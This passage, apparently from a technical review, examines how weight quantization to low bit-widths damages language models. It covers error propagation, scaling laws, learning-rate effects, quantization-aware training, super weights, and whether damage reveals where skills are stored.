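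$$\mathrm{SNR} = \underbrace{10\log_{10}\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}}_{M} + \underbrace{10\log_{10}\frac{w^\top\Sigma w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}}_{S} - \underbrace{10\log_{10}\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma\delta}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}}_{N}.$$

$M$ is larger when the weight error is smaller. $S$ measures how strongly the inputs excite the weights, and $N$ measures how strongly they excite the error. A difference of 10 decibels is a factor of ten in squared size.

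Going from 8 bits to 2 with GPTQ steadily lowered $M$, while $S$ could not change and $N$ barely did. So 2-bit error, when it first enters the network, is mainly a larger version of 4-bit error. The task affects only $S$ and $N$. At 3 bits, GSM8K text had the lowest ratio of three kinds of text, mainly because its inputs amplified the error more. This may be one reason arithmetic suffers early.

The error then passes through the later layers. If $R_l$ is the squared error entering layer $l$ as a share of the squared signal, $Q_l$ is the new error that the layer adds, and $G_l$ is the factor by which it amplifies or shrinks the old error, then

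$$R_{l+1} \approx G_l R_l + Q_l.$$

Suppose that at 4 bits each of 32 layers adds error with 0.002 times the signal's power (its squared size) and amplifies the power of existing error by 5 percent. After the last layer, the error has 0.15 times the signal's power. The earlier estimates for an asymmetric grid put error power 4.6 times higher at 3 bits and 25 times higher at 2, which raises the final ratio to 0.69 and 3.8. In this example, larger errors in each layer are enough to make the final error exceed the signal at 2 bits, without any new mechanism.

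In the signal-noise study, Zhou and colleagues found that this equation closely reproduced the error they measured in 3-bit Qwen3 models, and that inherited error outweighed new error at every depth. They did not report this test at 2 bits, where the error may be large enough to change $G_l$ itself, for instance by flipping gates, which would be a real change in behaviour.

Which pattern appears depends on the quantization method as well as the bit-width. At 3 bits, Qwen3-8B kept 83 percent of its above-chance performance with GPTQ and 38 percent with RTN. *Beyond 4 bits* reports that quantizing Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, to 2 bits with standard integer methods lowered its average score on seven question-answering tests from 71.0 percent to about 29 percent, the level of guessing. A 2-bit copy that used a codebook scored 61.8 percent without further training.

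A codebook method rounds several weights together to the closest pattern on a stored list. Eight weights at 2 bits each have 16 bits in total, enough to choose among 65,536 patterns. For Llama-3.1-8B, plain 2-bit rounding left a squared error of 0.28 times the squared size of the weights. An eight-weight codebook left 0.08, close to the earlier estimate of about 0.07 for 3-bit integers, which would explain why the model still works with a good 2-bit codebook.

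This evidence favours one process that crosses a threshold. "Collapse" is still a useful name for the state beyond it, where training-free repairs stop working. To test whether the change is sudden, researchers could add the difference between a 3-bit and a 2-bit copy's weights to the 3-bit copy in small steps and check whether patching stops working gradually or all at once.

### Why the same inputs fail under different quantizers

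The weight error is the same size for every prompt, but it worsens the model's predictions much more on some prompts than on others. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much quantization to 3 and 4 bits raised the loss on each of 10,000 web documents, using four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Across 50 pairs of quantized copies, the increases in loss had an average correlation of 0.82, so different quantization methods mostly raise the loss most on the same documents.

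The original model's activations partly predict which documents quantization affects most. Cutting the weights to 3 bits did more damage on documents with a smaller residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, in the last layer. The average correlations ranged from −0.66 to −0.80 across the four models. This is surprising, since large activations should magnify weight errors.

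The cause is RMSNorm, a step that rescales the residual stream before each attention or feed-forward part. It divides the values by their root-mean-square size and multiplies each channel by a learned factor, which is often small for the channels with the largest outliers. Take two states, (10, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 1, 1), with a factor of 0.1 for the first channel and 1 for the rest. RMSNorm turns them into about (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.15, 0.76, 0.76, 0.76). The first state was almost four times as long as the second before RMSNorm, but is less than a third as long afterward. Documents with few outliers therefore produce larger inputs to the quantized weights, and this amplifies the errors layer after layer.

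Outliers become harmful when a model's activations are rounded as well as its weights. They widen the gaps between the values that rounding allows, so the smaller values in the residual stream lose precision, as *PhaseQuant* (2026) describes.

Chang and colleagues used patching to locate the damage. They quantized Llama 3 8B to NF3, a 3-bit relative of NF4, then restored activations throughout the upper half of the network. The table shows the resulting perplexity on the 10% of documents most affected by quantization.

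| What they restored | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.02 |
| Attention outputs | 9.49 |
| $W_{\text{up}}$ outputs | 10.48 |
| Gate outputs | 6.43 |
| Whole feed-forward outputs | 5.92 |
| Full-precision model | 5.62 |

Restoring the gates removed most of the damage, but the errors came from the values the gates received rather than from their weights. Correcting only the gates' inputs lowered perplexity to 6.53, while returning their weights to 16 bits left it at 10.45. Similarly, the worst documents depended heavily on the last layers of the 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, yet restoring the weights of its last seven layers reduced perplexity only from 8.67 to 8.05, against 5.60 at full precision. This fits the finding that most of the error is inherited from earlier layers.

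The worst documents covered all 24 topics in a standard classification and looked ordinary. Chang and colleagues also found that quantization did less harm to rare material, which seems to contradict the trivia results. A 3-bit Mistral model lost more than 10 points on questions about moderately popular entities, and lost least on the most popular and most obscure ones. As in the biography tests, scores on obscure entities may have been too low to fall much, so even a small drop could be a large share of what the model knew. Documents that the original model already predicts badly may likewise have less room to get worse.

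### Neurons and features

Counts of active neurons change little at 4 bits. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) compared 16-bit models with 8-bit and 4-bit (NF4) copies in the first, middle and last layers. Dead neurons, whose activations stay near zero on every input, made up 23.35 percent of the first layer of OPT-6.7B at 16 bits and 23.43 percent in NF4. The number of neurons with a strong influence on the answer rose from 966 to 1,104 in Phi-2 and fell from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B. Similar counts can come from different neurons, so the overlap measure used by Zhou and colleagues is more informative.

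Individual features change much more. Duan compared the activity of interpretable features that a sparse autoencoder had found in each original model, using the same text before and after rounding the weights. A feature "survived" if the correlation between its original and new activity was above 0.9, and was "damaged" if the correlation was below 0.5.

| Weights | Pythia-70M: survived | Gemma-2-2B: survived | Gemma-2-2B: damaged |
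|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 98.3% | 99.1% | 0% |
| 6 bits | 62.4% | 51.3% | 0% |
| 5 bits | 38.0% | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 bits | 14.5% | 12.4% | 54.7% |

The steep losses at 4 bits partly reflect crude rounding, because Duan used RTN with one scale per channel. The rounded weights had a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the originals, which implies about three times the error power of int4 with groups of 128. The Gemma results also need checking, because the unrounded model had a perplexity of 46 even by the more favourable of Duan's two methods, while Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured 8.73 for the same model. Something in the set-up may have disturbed the model before any rounding.

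These losses are compatible with the high overlap of main directions in larger 4-bit models, because the top 50 directions carry most of the signal, while many of the thousands of features are weak. Strength was the best single predictor of whether a feature survived in Duan's data. At 6 bits, 92 percent of Gemma's features in the top quarter by peak activity survived, compared with 5 percent in the bottom quarter. A researcher who uses such features to monitor a model would therefore have to check them again on the quantized copy, starting with the weakest.

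## Why do some models lose more than others at the same bit-width?

The same quantizer can badly damage one model and have little effect on another. Small models usually lose more than large ones, but training matters too. Damage from rounding tends to rise when developers lower the learning rate near the end of training, and it falls when they train the model with the rounding already in place. Two models can therefore lose different amounts at int4 even if they store their skills in the same way.

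*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) applied one GPTQ recipe, calibrated on 128 samples of Wikipedia text, to five models and evaluated them on four medical tests. The losses were negligible in every model at 8 bits but substantial at 4 bits, where their size depended on the model.

### More data for the same size

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained small language models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, then rounded their weights with GPTQ. Rounding raised the loss more in models that had seen more data, and less in larger models trained on the same data. The increase fits the formula

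$$\delta_{\text{PTQ}} = C_T\,\frac{D^{\gamma_D}}{N^{\gamma_N}}\,e^{-P/\gamma_{\text{post}}},$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens, $N$ the number of parameters and $P$ the number of bits per weight after rounding. The other symbols are positive constants fitted to the data. The exponents $\gamma_D$ and $\gamma_N$ came out similar, so the damage depends mostly on the number of tokens per parameter. If both exponents were 0.5, for example, four times as much data would double the damage, and four times as many parameters would halve it. The exponential term fits the earlier estimate that each lost bit multiplies the error power by roughly five.

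More data also makes the original model better, so the two effects compete. If $BD^{-\beta}$ is the part of the original loss that more data can remove, the loss after rounding is lowest at

$$D^* = \left(\frac{\beta B}{\gamma_D C_T}\,N^{\gamma_N}\,e^{P/\gamma_{\text{post}}}\right)^{1/(\beta+\gamma_D)}.$$

After a certain amount of training, $D^*$, further training makes the rounded model worse even though the 16-bit model keeps improving. $D^*$ grows exponentially with the number of bits, so a model reaches it much sooner at 3 bits than at 8.

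Kumar and colleagues suggest that more training packs more information into each weight, so the same error destroys more of it. This resembles the case of the biography models that were already full of facts. But they measured only loss, not task performance, and the largest models in their wider study had 1.7 billion parameters.

The formula also suggests that larger models may seem more robust partly because they are trained on fewer tokens per parameter. Developers often train a whole family of models on similar data, so the small ones get far more tokens per parameter. Kumar and colleagues put Llama 3 8B at about 2,000. With the same data, the 70-billion-parameter version would have about 230 and the 405-billion-parameter version about 40. If the exponents are equal, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter would be as fragile as the 8-billion-parameter one.

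### The learning rate as a rival explanation

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argue that earlier studies mistook the effect of the learning rate for an effect of data. They used GPTQ to round the weights of hundreds of checkpoints from six open training projects. The models had up to 32 billion parameters and were trained on up to 15 trillion tokens.

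The clearest evidence comes from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. Its developers held the learning rate constant for about 10 trillion tokens and then lowered it. The damage from 4-bit rounding rose early in training, stayed roughly level for trillions of tokens, and rose sharply when the learning rate fell. The model had seen over 3,000 tokens per parameter by the end of the constant phase, so a large amount of data did not by itself keep raising the damage.

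A single training run can't show what would have happened with less data, so Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also trained a 160-million-parameter model themselves. They kept the learning rate constant for up to 100 billion tokens and branched off shorter runs by lowering the rate after 12, 28, 46, 64 or 82 billion. Cutting the weights to 4 bits did comparable damage to the resulting models, although the longest run had used eight times as much data as the shortest.

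They then repeated the earlier experiment with two learning-rate schedules. Under a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually throughout training, the damage grew with the amount of training data, as Kumar and colleagues had found. When the rate stayed constant until a final decay, the damage grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and did not grow at all in a 160-million-parameter one.

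Both findings can be true. The formula can describe models trained on a cosine schedule, where a longer run also spends more steps at low learning rates, but it is misleading when used to predict the effect of data under a different schedule. Data may still have some effect of its own, since the damage did grow in the 70-million-parameter model, which had fewer parameters to store what it learned. The rival study does not refute the claim that larger models lose less at a fixed amount of data, because it was not designed to test that claim.

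### Why a lower learning rate could make rounding worse

The curvature term in the earlier expansion of the loss offers an explanation. If rounding errors are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected increase in loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta\right] = \tfrac12\,\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H),$$

where the trace, $\mathrm{tr}(H)$, adds up the curvature over all the weights. In the 160-million-parameter model, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues estimated that the trace stayed stable while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when it fell. Large training steps tend to throw a model out of a narrow valley. Small steps let it settle into one, where the loss is lower but the walls are steeper.

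In training runs with higher peak learning rates, rounding moved the weights further but raised the loss less. The size of the rounding error therefore cannot explain the difference, but a flatter loss surface around the weights can. Two of these runs, with peak rates of 0.001 and 0.003, had similar losses before rounding, but the 0.003 run had the lower loss afterwards. The researchers present the link between learning rate, curvature and damage as a hypothesis because they did not change the curvature on its own.

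Averaging the weights of several checkpoints also helps. In a 160-million-parameter model trained at a constant learning rate, the averaged weights did worse at full precision than weights from a normal learning-rate decay, but matched or beat them at 3 bits.

### Damage at each stage of SmolLM3

After the main training, developers put a model through several shorter stages. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues rounded SmolLM3's weights to 3 bits after each stage and measured the model's loss and its average accuracy on 12 benchmarks.

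| Stage | Purpose | Effect on 3-bit damage |
|---|---|---|
| Context extension | Handling longer texts | Falls |
| Mid-training | General reasoning | Rises sharply |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Skills in particular domains | Falls |
| Preference optimization | Preferred styles of answer | Falls |
| Final merge | 90% preference-optimized weights, 10% from a mid-training checkpoint | Lower than in either part |

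These stages differ in their data, objective and learning rate, so the results do not show which of those caused each change. The accuracy measure also exaggerates damage in better models, because it divides the drop in accuracy by the original error rate. A four-point drop counts as 10 percent for a model that starts at 60 percent accuracy and 20 percent for one that starts at 80. The rise in mid-training also appeared in the model's loss, so the accuracy measure cannot fully explain it.

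### Training on after the model stops improving

The collapse Armstrong found in Pythia-160m looks like an extreme case of the same pattern, but he attributes its timing to the point when the model's full-precision perplexity reached its best value, at step 77,000. The damage from int4 started to climb soon afterwards, when the learning rate was still at almost half its maximum.

| Training step | Learning rate (share of maximum) | Full-precision perplexity | Rise at int4 | Rise at 8 bits |
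|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | 57% | 33.7 | 11% | 0.11% |
| 83,000 | 44% | 34.4 | 19% | 0.11% |
| 100,000 | 29% | 34.0 | 47% | 0.20% |
| 120,000 | 16% | 34.9 | 158% | 0.56% |
| 143,000 | 10% | 35.3 | 517% | 0.79% |

Armstrong concludes that the immediate cause of the damage is further updates after the model has converged, rather than the falling learning rate. He cannot separate the two with his data, because the rate fell throughout this period and the damage grew fastest when the rate was lowest.

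He also suggests that weights drift to positions between the int4 levels, where rounding error is largest. This could account for only a small part of the collapse. If every weight sat halfway between two levels, the error power would be $\Delta^2/4$, three times its usual value of $\Delta^2/12$. But the loss per token added by rounding grew 17-fold between steps 70,000 and 143,000, from 0.11 to 1.82. Unless the grid became much coarser, the model must have become more sensitive to errors of the same size.

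The same growing sensitivity appears to have affected the 8-bit copy, but the effect was too small to notice. Armstrong instead sees a difference in kind between 4 and 8 bits. An 8-bit grid has about 17 times as many steps as a 4-bit grid across the same range, which makes its error power about 290 times smaller. Dividing 1.82 by 290 gives a rise in perplexity of 0.6 percent, close to the 0.79 percent he measured.

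Armstrong reports no measurement of the curvature around the minimum, and a level perplexity during training does not show that the minimum is flat. His paper therefore does not establish that a flat minimum failed to protect the model, although its title, *When Flat Minima Fail*, suggests this. One of his checks found that outliers among the weights became less extreme as the damage grew sharply, so they are unlikely to have caused it.

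Armstrong also resumed training from step 70,000 under three schedules. Repeatedly restarting at the maximum learning rate increased the int4 damage from 12.3 to 16.7 percent, which seems to contradict the finding that high rates help. However, these runs used about 8,000 tokens per step instead of 2 million, and perplexity rose from about 34 to 44 even with the schedule unchanged. The runs are therefore weak evidence of how normal training would have continued.

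### How a model trains with rounding in place

Quantization-aware training (QAT) lets the weights adapt to the grid before release. For each batch of text, the computer does the following:

1. It rounds a high-precision master copy of the weights, $w$, to the grid values $\hat w$.
2. In the forward pass, it runs the model with $\hat w$ and computes the loss $L$.
3. In the backward pass, it computes how the loss would change with $\hat w$ and applies that gradient to $w$.
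4. It updates the master copy and starts again with the next batch.

At the end, the developer keeps only the integers and their scales. Because rounding has no useful slope, the third step uses an approximation called the straight-through estimator:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat w}\cdot \mathbf{1}(w \text{ lies within the grid's range}),$$

where the last factor is 1 inside the range and 0 outside it. Suppose the step is 0.1 and a master weight is 0.34, so the model runs with 0.3. If each update adds 0.004, the master weight reaches 0.352 after three updates, and the model switches to 0.4. Without the master copy, 0.3 would become 0.304, round back to 0.3 and never change.

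The approximation can also make weights oscillate. If the best value were 0.33, the gradient would push the weight up whenever the model used 0.3 and down whenever it used 0.4. The master weight would then hover around 0.35, and its rounded value would keep flipping between 0.3 and 0.4. Song and colleagues describe ways to dampen these swings or freeze the weights that flip most.

QAT does not make four bits equivalent to 16. Kumar and colleagues found that training with $P_w$-bit weights has about the same effect on the loss as reducing the number of parameters to

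$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\left(1-e^{-P_w/\gamma_w}\right).$$

*1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses the same idea for very low-precision weights. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026), a theoretical study of a much simpler model, instead describes the effect of one form of low-precision training as a loss of effective data plus an added error.

Training at low precision also makes a model more robust to later rounding, but Kumar and colleagues found that damage grew quickly once the final precision fell below the training precision. A model trained at 4 bits could therefore still degrade badly when rounded to 3.

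### QAT for reasoning models

Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?*, tested QAT at 3 and 2 bits because they found 4-bit weights nearly lossless without it. Their best recipe starts from weights that GPTQ has already adjusted, then uses distillation to train the quantized model to match the full-precision model's next-token probabilities. The last stage is reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B.

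| Test | Full precision | 3-bit GPTQ | 3-bit QAT | 2-bit GPTQ | 2-bit QAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.5% | 91.7% | 93.5% | 5.3% | 83.0% |
| MATH-500 | 95.3% | 90.1% | 93.5% | 4.8% | 78.3% |
| AIME-120 | 58.9% | 34.2% | 41.1% | 0% | 22.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 56.1% | 38.1% | 45.8% | 20.7% | 25.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 48.4% | 20.8% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |

At 2 bits, training restored most of the model's ability on the two easier mathematics tests, but the model solved no programming problems and its science score was no better than guessing. The training data consisted of mathematics problems, so this pattern probably reflects the choice of data rather than which skills need the most bits. At 3 bits, where the initial damage was smaller, the same training also restored much of the programming score.

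Distillation worked better than ordinary fine-tuning on written solutions. After plain rounding to 3 bits, Qwen3-4B averaged 0.8 percent on the three mathematics tests. Distillation raised that average to 73.6 percent, and fine-tuning raised it to 61.5 percent. Lv and colleagues suggest that distillation preserves the original model's uncertainty by matching its full set of probabilities, while written solutions supply only one correct token at a time.

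Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes answers correctly. It raised the average score of a badly damaged 1.5-billion-parameter model only from 10.4 to 10.8 percent when applied directly, because the model gave too few correct answers to reward. After distillation brought the model to 55.5 percent, reinforcement learning added 1.3 points. The full-precision model did not go through this last stage of training, so some of the final score may reflect new ability rather than recovered ability.

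The GPTQ results also show that size alone does not determine how much a model loses. At 3 bits, Qwen3-0.6B lost 69 percent of its average score and Qwen3-4B lost 22 percent. But DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model also lost 22 percent, despite being less than half the size of Qwen3-4B.

### Models released for 4-bit use

Google released quantization-aware training (QAT) versions of its open-weight Gemma 4 models in five sizes in June 2026, according to Android Authority's *The latest Gemma 4 models use a training trick* (2026). All five come in Q4_0, a 4-bit format with one scale per small block of weights. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate format for phones that mixes 2-bit and 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations. In *Gemma 4 QAT models*, Google claims higher quality than standard post-training quantization, but the text gives no benchmark scores.

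Companies that convert Google's QAT weights report mixed results. TheStageAI's *gemma 4 E4B it qat* reports that starting from these weights lowered KL divergence at the same file size, while benchmark scores changed less. Unsloth found that converting the weights to plain Q4_0 reduced accuracy, even though Google trained them for Q4_0, and it chose a different 4-bit format. One possible reason for the lower accuracy is that the converter calculates the scales slightly differently from the training software, which would bring back some of the rounding error that training had reduced.

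Google has since changed its method for a related model that turns text, images and other inputs into vectors for search. Instead of using QAT during fine-tuning, *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes a separate final stage of distillation, in which the quantized model learns from a frozen full-precision copy. This narrowed the gap between the two copies on some tests, which is consistent with the success of distillation in reasoning models.

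A large model may not need such training. *OSFP4* (2026) reports that quantizing the weights of Gemma 4 31B to NVFP4 lowered its average score from 75.2 to 74.4 with round-to-nearest and to 74.9 with GPTQ.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI made int4 the standard format for its large reasoning model, Kimi K2 Thinking. Moonshot says it feared large losses over long chains of reasoning, so it used quantization-aware training (QAT) after the main training. It applied int4 to the model's experts, the parts of the network that each process only some of the tokens, and reports roughly twice the generation speed. The model card calls this speed-up "lossless", but all the published benchmark scores come from the int4 version, so they don't show how a 16-bit version would have scored.

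### Separating a skill from its training history

These results make it risky to compare skills across models. If one model loses 2 points in arithmetic at int4 and another loses 10, the reason may be that the second finished training at a lower learning rate. In the scaling study of Qwen3 and Llama 3, differences between model families were larger than most differences between abilities, and the families' training histories could be one reason.

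Comparing skills within one model is safer, because the skills share a learning-rate schedule. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found similar patterns across individual benchmarks, which suggests that the schedule often raises or lowers the damage to many skills together. But a model can learn different skills at different stages. SmolLM3 received general reasoning training in the stage that raised 3-bit damage the most. If its reasoning proved more fragile than its factual recall, the cause could be either reasoning itself or the stage in which the model learned it.

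Researchers could separate these explanations by rounding the same model's weights to four bits before and after the learning rate falls, and again after each later stage, then comparing the order in which its skills weaken. If reasoning weakened first at every checkpoint, the learning-rate schedule would be unlikely to explain its fragility. If the order changed between checkpoints, the int4 score would depend more on the model's training than on the skill being tested.

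## Does the damage show where a capability is stored?

Rounding damage shows which weights a model depends on, but it alone does not show where the model stores a skill, because a skill can depend on weights that hold nothing specific to it. Studies that round one part of a network at a time come closer to an answer, but most have measured only perplexity or a single skill.

The case for reading storage from damage usually starts with a result like the 3-bit Llama model that kept most of its score on academic questions but lost most of it on word problems. It then rests on three premises:

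1. Int4 disturbs all weights alike.
2. A skill that fails first therefore needs more precision than the others.
3. The weights that need this precision hold the skill.

### Equal errors, unequal effects

With plain rounding, the first premise is nearly true of the weights but not of the model's behaviour. In *Component Type, Not Reconstruction Error, Predicts Attention Quantization Sensitivity*, Dewage, Pensky and De Silva (2026) rounded one attention matrix at a time in nine models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. Each attention layer has four matrices. The query and key matrices determine which tokens receive attention, the value matrix determines what information those tokens pass on, and the output matrix writes the result back to the residual stream.

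At 3 bits with RTN, the error relative to the size of the weights varied by less than 5 percent between layers for 28 of the 36 combinations of model and matrix type. But perplexity rose much more for some matrices than for others, and the size of the weight error explained only 4.4 percent of that variation in the median case.

The type of matrix was a better guide to the damage. In seven of the nine models, value matrices caused the largest share, between 38 and 51 percent. In Llama 3 8B they caused 42 percent, although they hold only about a tenth of the attention weights. Dewage and colleagues suggest that errors in the values pass almost directly into the layer's output, while errors in queries and keys first go through the softmax, which can dampen them. If so, value matrices are sensitive because of how their errors travel, and they don't necessarily store more than the other matrices.

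The study also reports that, in seven models, a matrix's layer predicts damage better than its type does. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because sorting about 120 matrices at random into 30 groups of four would explain about a quarter of the variation, and the layers explained 24 percent on average.

Quantizers such as GPTQ and AWQ make the disturbance less even by design. When Dewage and colleagues switched from RTN to GPTQ, the type of matrix that caused the most damage when quantized changed in two of seven models, including Llama 2 7B, where it changed from the value to the output matrices. The original model was the same in both cases, so the location of the damage must depend partly on the quantizer. Many 4-bit files also keep some layers at 16 bits, and those layers show no damage however much they store.

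### Why a skill can fail first

The second premise fails because tests differ in more than the skill they measure. Suppose two skills use exactly the same weights, and rounding gives every token a 1 percent chance of being wrong. The score falls 1 point on a test with one-token answers and 18 points on a test that needs 20 correct tokens in a row.

Smaller margins or stricter scoring can also make one skill look more fragile than another, which is partly why studies rank skills in different orders. When a model learned a skill during training may matter too. All of these differences can exist even if both skills use the same weights.

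### One number that can wreck a model

The third premise is wrong because a skill can need a weight that doesn't store it. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest counterexample. It reports that setting a single weight, which it calls a super weight, to zero can destroy a model's ability to write text, raising perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reducing accuracy to the level of guessing.

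In Llama-7B, the super weight is one entry in the $W_{\text{down}}$ matrix of the third layer. *The Super Weight*, Apple's summary of its own research, says that removing thousands of other outliers, some larger than the super weight, does only marginal harm.

A 16-bit weight can hold at most 16 bits of information, slightly less than two of the 8.2-bit university facts in the biography experiments need, so it cannot hold a model's grammar, arithmetic and knowledge of history. Apple traces the weight's effect to one very large activation, which the residual stream carries through the later layers regardless of the prompt. This activation lowers the scores of common words such as "the". Without it, those words take probability away from more meaningful ones.

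*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) repeated the test on five models. Guessing gets about 25 percent of the questions right on ARC-Easy, a school science test.

| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
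| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

OLMo-7B is the most informative case. Its perplexity rose 4,400-fold, so it could no longer write sensible text, but it kept almost three-quarters of its above-chance accuracy on the science questions. Much of its science knowledge must have survived the loss of weights it needed for writing. The test removed only two of the four super weights Apple lists for this model, which may be why the damage was incomplete.

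Subramanian and colleagues also zeroed two of the largest weights in each of five other models and saw no effect. They conclude that super weights are not universal. But they chose these weights by size instead of looking for the huge activations that identify a super weight, so they may have missed any super weights in those models.

They then trained only the weights that seemed most important. Training 4,096 of them lowered OLMo-1B's ARC-Easy score from 60.7 to 26.3 percent, while training 4,096 random weights in the same type of matrix raised it to 64.2 percent. The random test was run only once, but the comparison suggests that the weights a model needs most are a poor place to add a skill.

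Quantizing to int4 may not reveal a super weight, because a super weight is likely to be the largest weight in its group. A symmetric grid would then preserve it but represent its 127 neighbours more coarsely. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that round-to-nearest works with much larger groups if the quantizer preserves the super weight and clips the other outliers.

### Rounding one layer or component at a time

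A layer's position also affects how much harm its errors do. *MXSens* (2026) rounded one layer at a time and measured the error in the model's final output. In Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, errors from early layers grew as they passed through the network and did the most harm. In Qwen1.5-7B, the middle layers were the most sensitive.

Suppose each layer of a 32-layer network amplifies the power of existing error by 5 percent, as in the earlier example. An error that enters at the first layer reaches the output with 4.5 times the power of an equal error from the last layer. The first layer would look more important even if both layers stored the same amount.

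Some of the evidence points to a plausible location. When Zhou and colleagues rounded single components to 4 bits in their study of factual recall, feed-forward matrices were more fragile than attention matrices in Llama and Mistral, as we would expect if feed-forward layers store facts. The most critical matrices were $W_{\text{down}}$ and the value matrices. But no component stood out in Qwen and Gemma, although they have the same two kinds of layer and recalled the same kinds of facts. Either Qwen and Gemma store facts differently, or the damage in Llama and Mistral reflects something besides storage.

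### A precision map is also a budget

Some developers publish which parts of a model they keep at high precision, and it is tempting to read such a list as a map of abilities. NVIDIA compressed Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters, from 1,121 GB to 352.3 GB by mixing formats:

| Part of the network | Precision |
|---|---|
| Attention matrices | 16 bits |
| Embedding and output layers | 16 bits |
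| Mamba layers, which carry a running summary of the text | 8 bits |
| Shared experts, which process every token | 8 bits |
| Routed experts, each of which processes only some tokens | 4 bits (NVFP4) |

Experts are feed-forward networks. If damage showed where an ability is stored, this table would suggest that the most delicate abilities are in attention, while the Llama results would suggest that they are in the feed-forward layers.

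The table is easier to explain as a way to allocate a limited number of bits. The compressed model averages 5.03 bits per weight. The routed experts are stored in NVFP4, which takes 4.5 bits per weight including its scales, and the other parts take 8 or 16, so the experts must hold between 85 and 95 percent of the weights. Keeping attention at 16 bits adds little to the file, but keeping the experts at 16 bits would undo the compression.

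*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) gives another reason. Its models have few attention layers, which the developers kept at 16 bits during 4-bit training to preserve accuracy. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes the same split in a small module that drafts several tokens ahead. The developers put the module's experts at 4 bits for speed, because the experts and the output layer took up most of the drafting time.

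NVIDIA considered each layer's sensitivity but judged the results by overall accuracy. For the routed experts, it chose the scale-setting method that best preserved benchmark results, at a median of 98.5 percent of the 16-bit model's scores. This process does not link any part of the network to a particular skill.

### What other methods find

Researchers have also looked for where models store knowledge without rounding any weights. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews two influential results. Geva and colleagues described feed-forward layers as memories that respond to certain inputs with stored associations, and Meng and colleagues changed specific facts by editing the weights of middle feed-forward layers. Editing gives better evidence of where a fact is stored than general damage does, because a successful edit changes one fact and leaves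 others alone. Other studies link the upper layers to arithmetic and multi-step reasoning.

Wang and colleagues looked for differences between knowledge and reasoning tasks inside unrounded models. They trained probes to predict the right option in multiple-choice questions from activations just before the answer. The probes improved steadily through the middle and late layers on two knowledge tests, but in Llama and OLMo models they stayed close to the baseline on two reasoning tests.

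The contrast was less clear in Qwen2.5-7B, where the best probe beat the baseline by 18 points on a logic test and by 22 on one of the knowledge tests. A probe may also fail on a mathematics question because the model has not yet worked out the answer. The study makes no causal claim, since it did not disable or replace any part of the network. It shows when an answer becomes readable in the activations but does not identify the weights that produced it.

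*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) provides the most relevant evidence. It separates directions in the weights by how sharply the loss curves along them. Each memorized passage produces sharp curvature in its own direction, so that curvature nearly vanishes when averaged over many texts. Curvature stays high on average along the directions used by mechanisms that many texts share. Removing the directions with low average curvature should therefore harm memorized material most.

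For each feed-forward matrix $W$, they ran about 20 million tokens through the model. From these they computed $A$, which describes how the matrix's inputs vary together, and $G$, which does the same for the gradients at its output. If $v_j$ and $u_i$ are the eigenvectors of $A$ and $G$, with eigenvalues $\mu_j$ and $\lambda_i$, then

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j,$$

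and the curvature along each component is approximately $\lambda_i\mu_j$. They kept the steepest components until these accounted for 60 percent of the total curvature and set the rest to zero. They did this to two of the three feed-forward matrices in three late layers of OLMo-2 7B.

| Type of task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the answer in a supplied text | 93–99% |
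| Closed-book questions | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same working as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy also fell more on rare types of fact than on common ones. It fell by 78 percent on naming a company's chief executive but hardly changed on some of the most common types.

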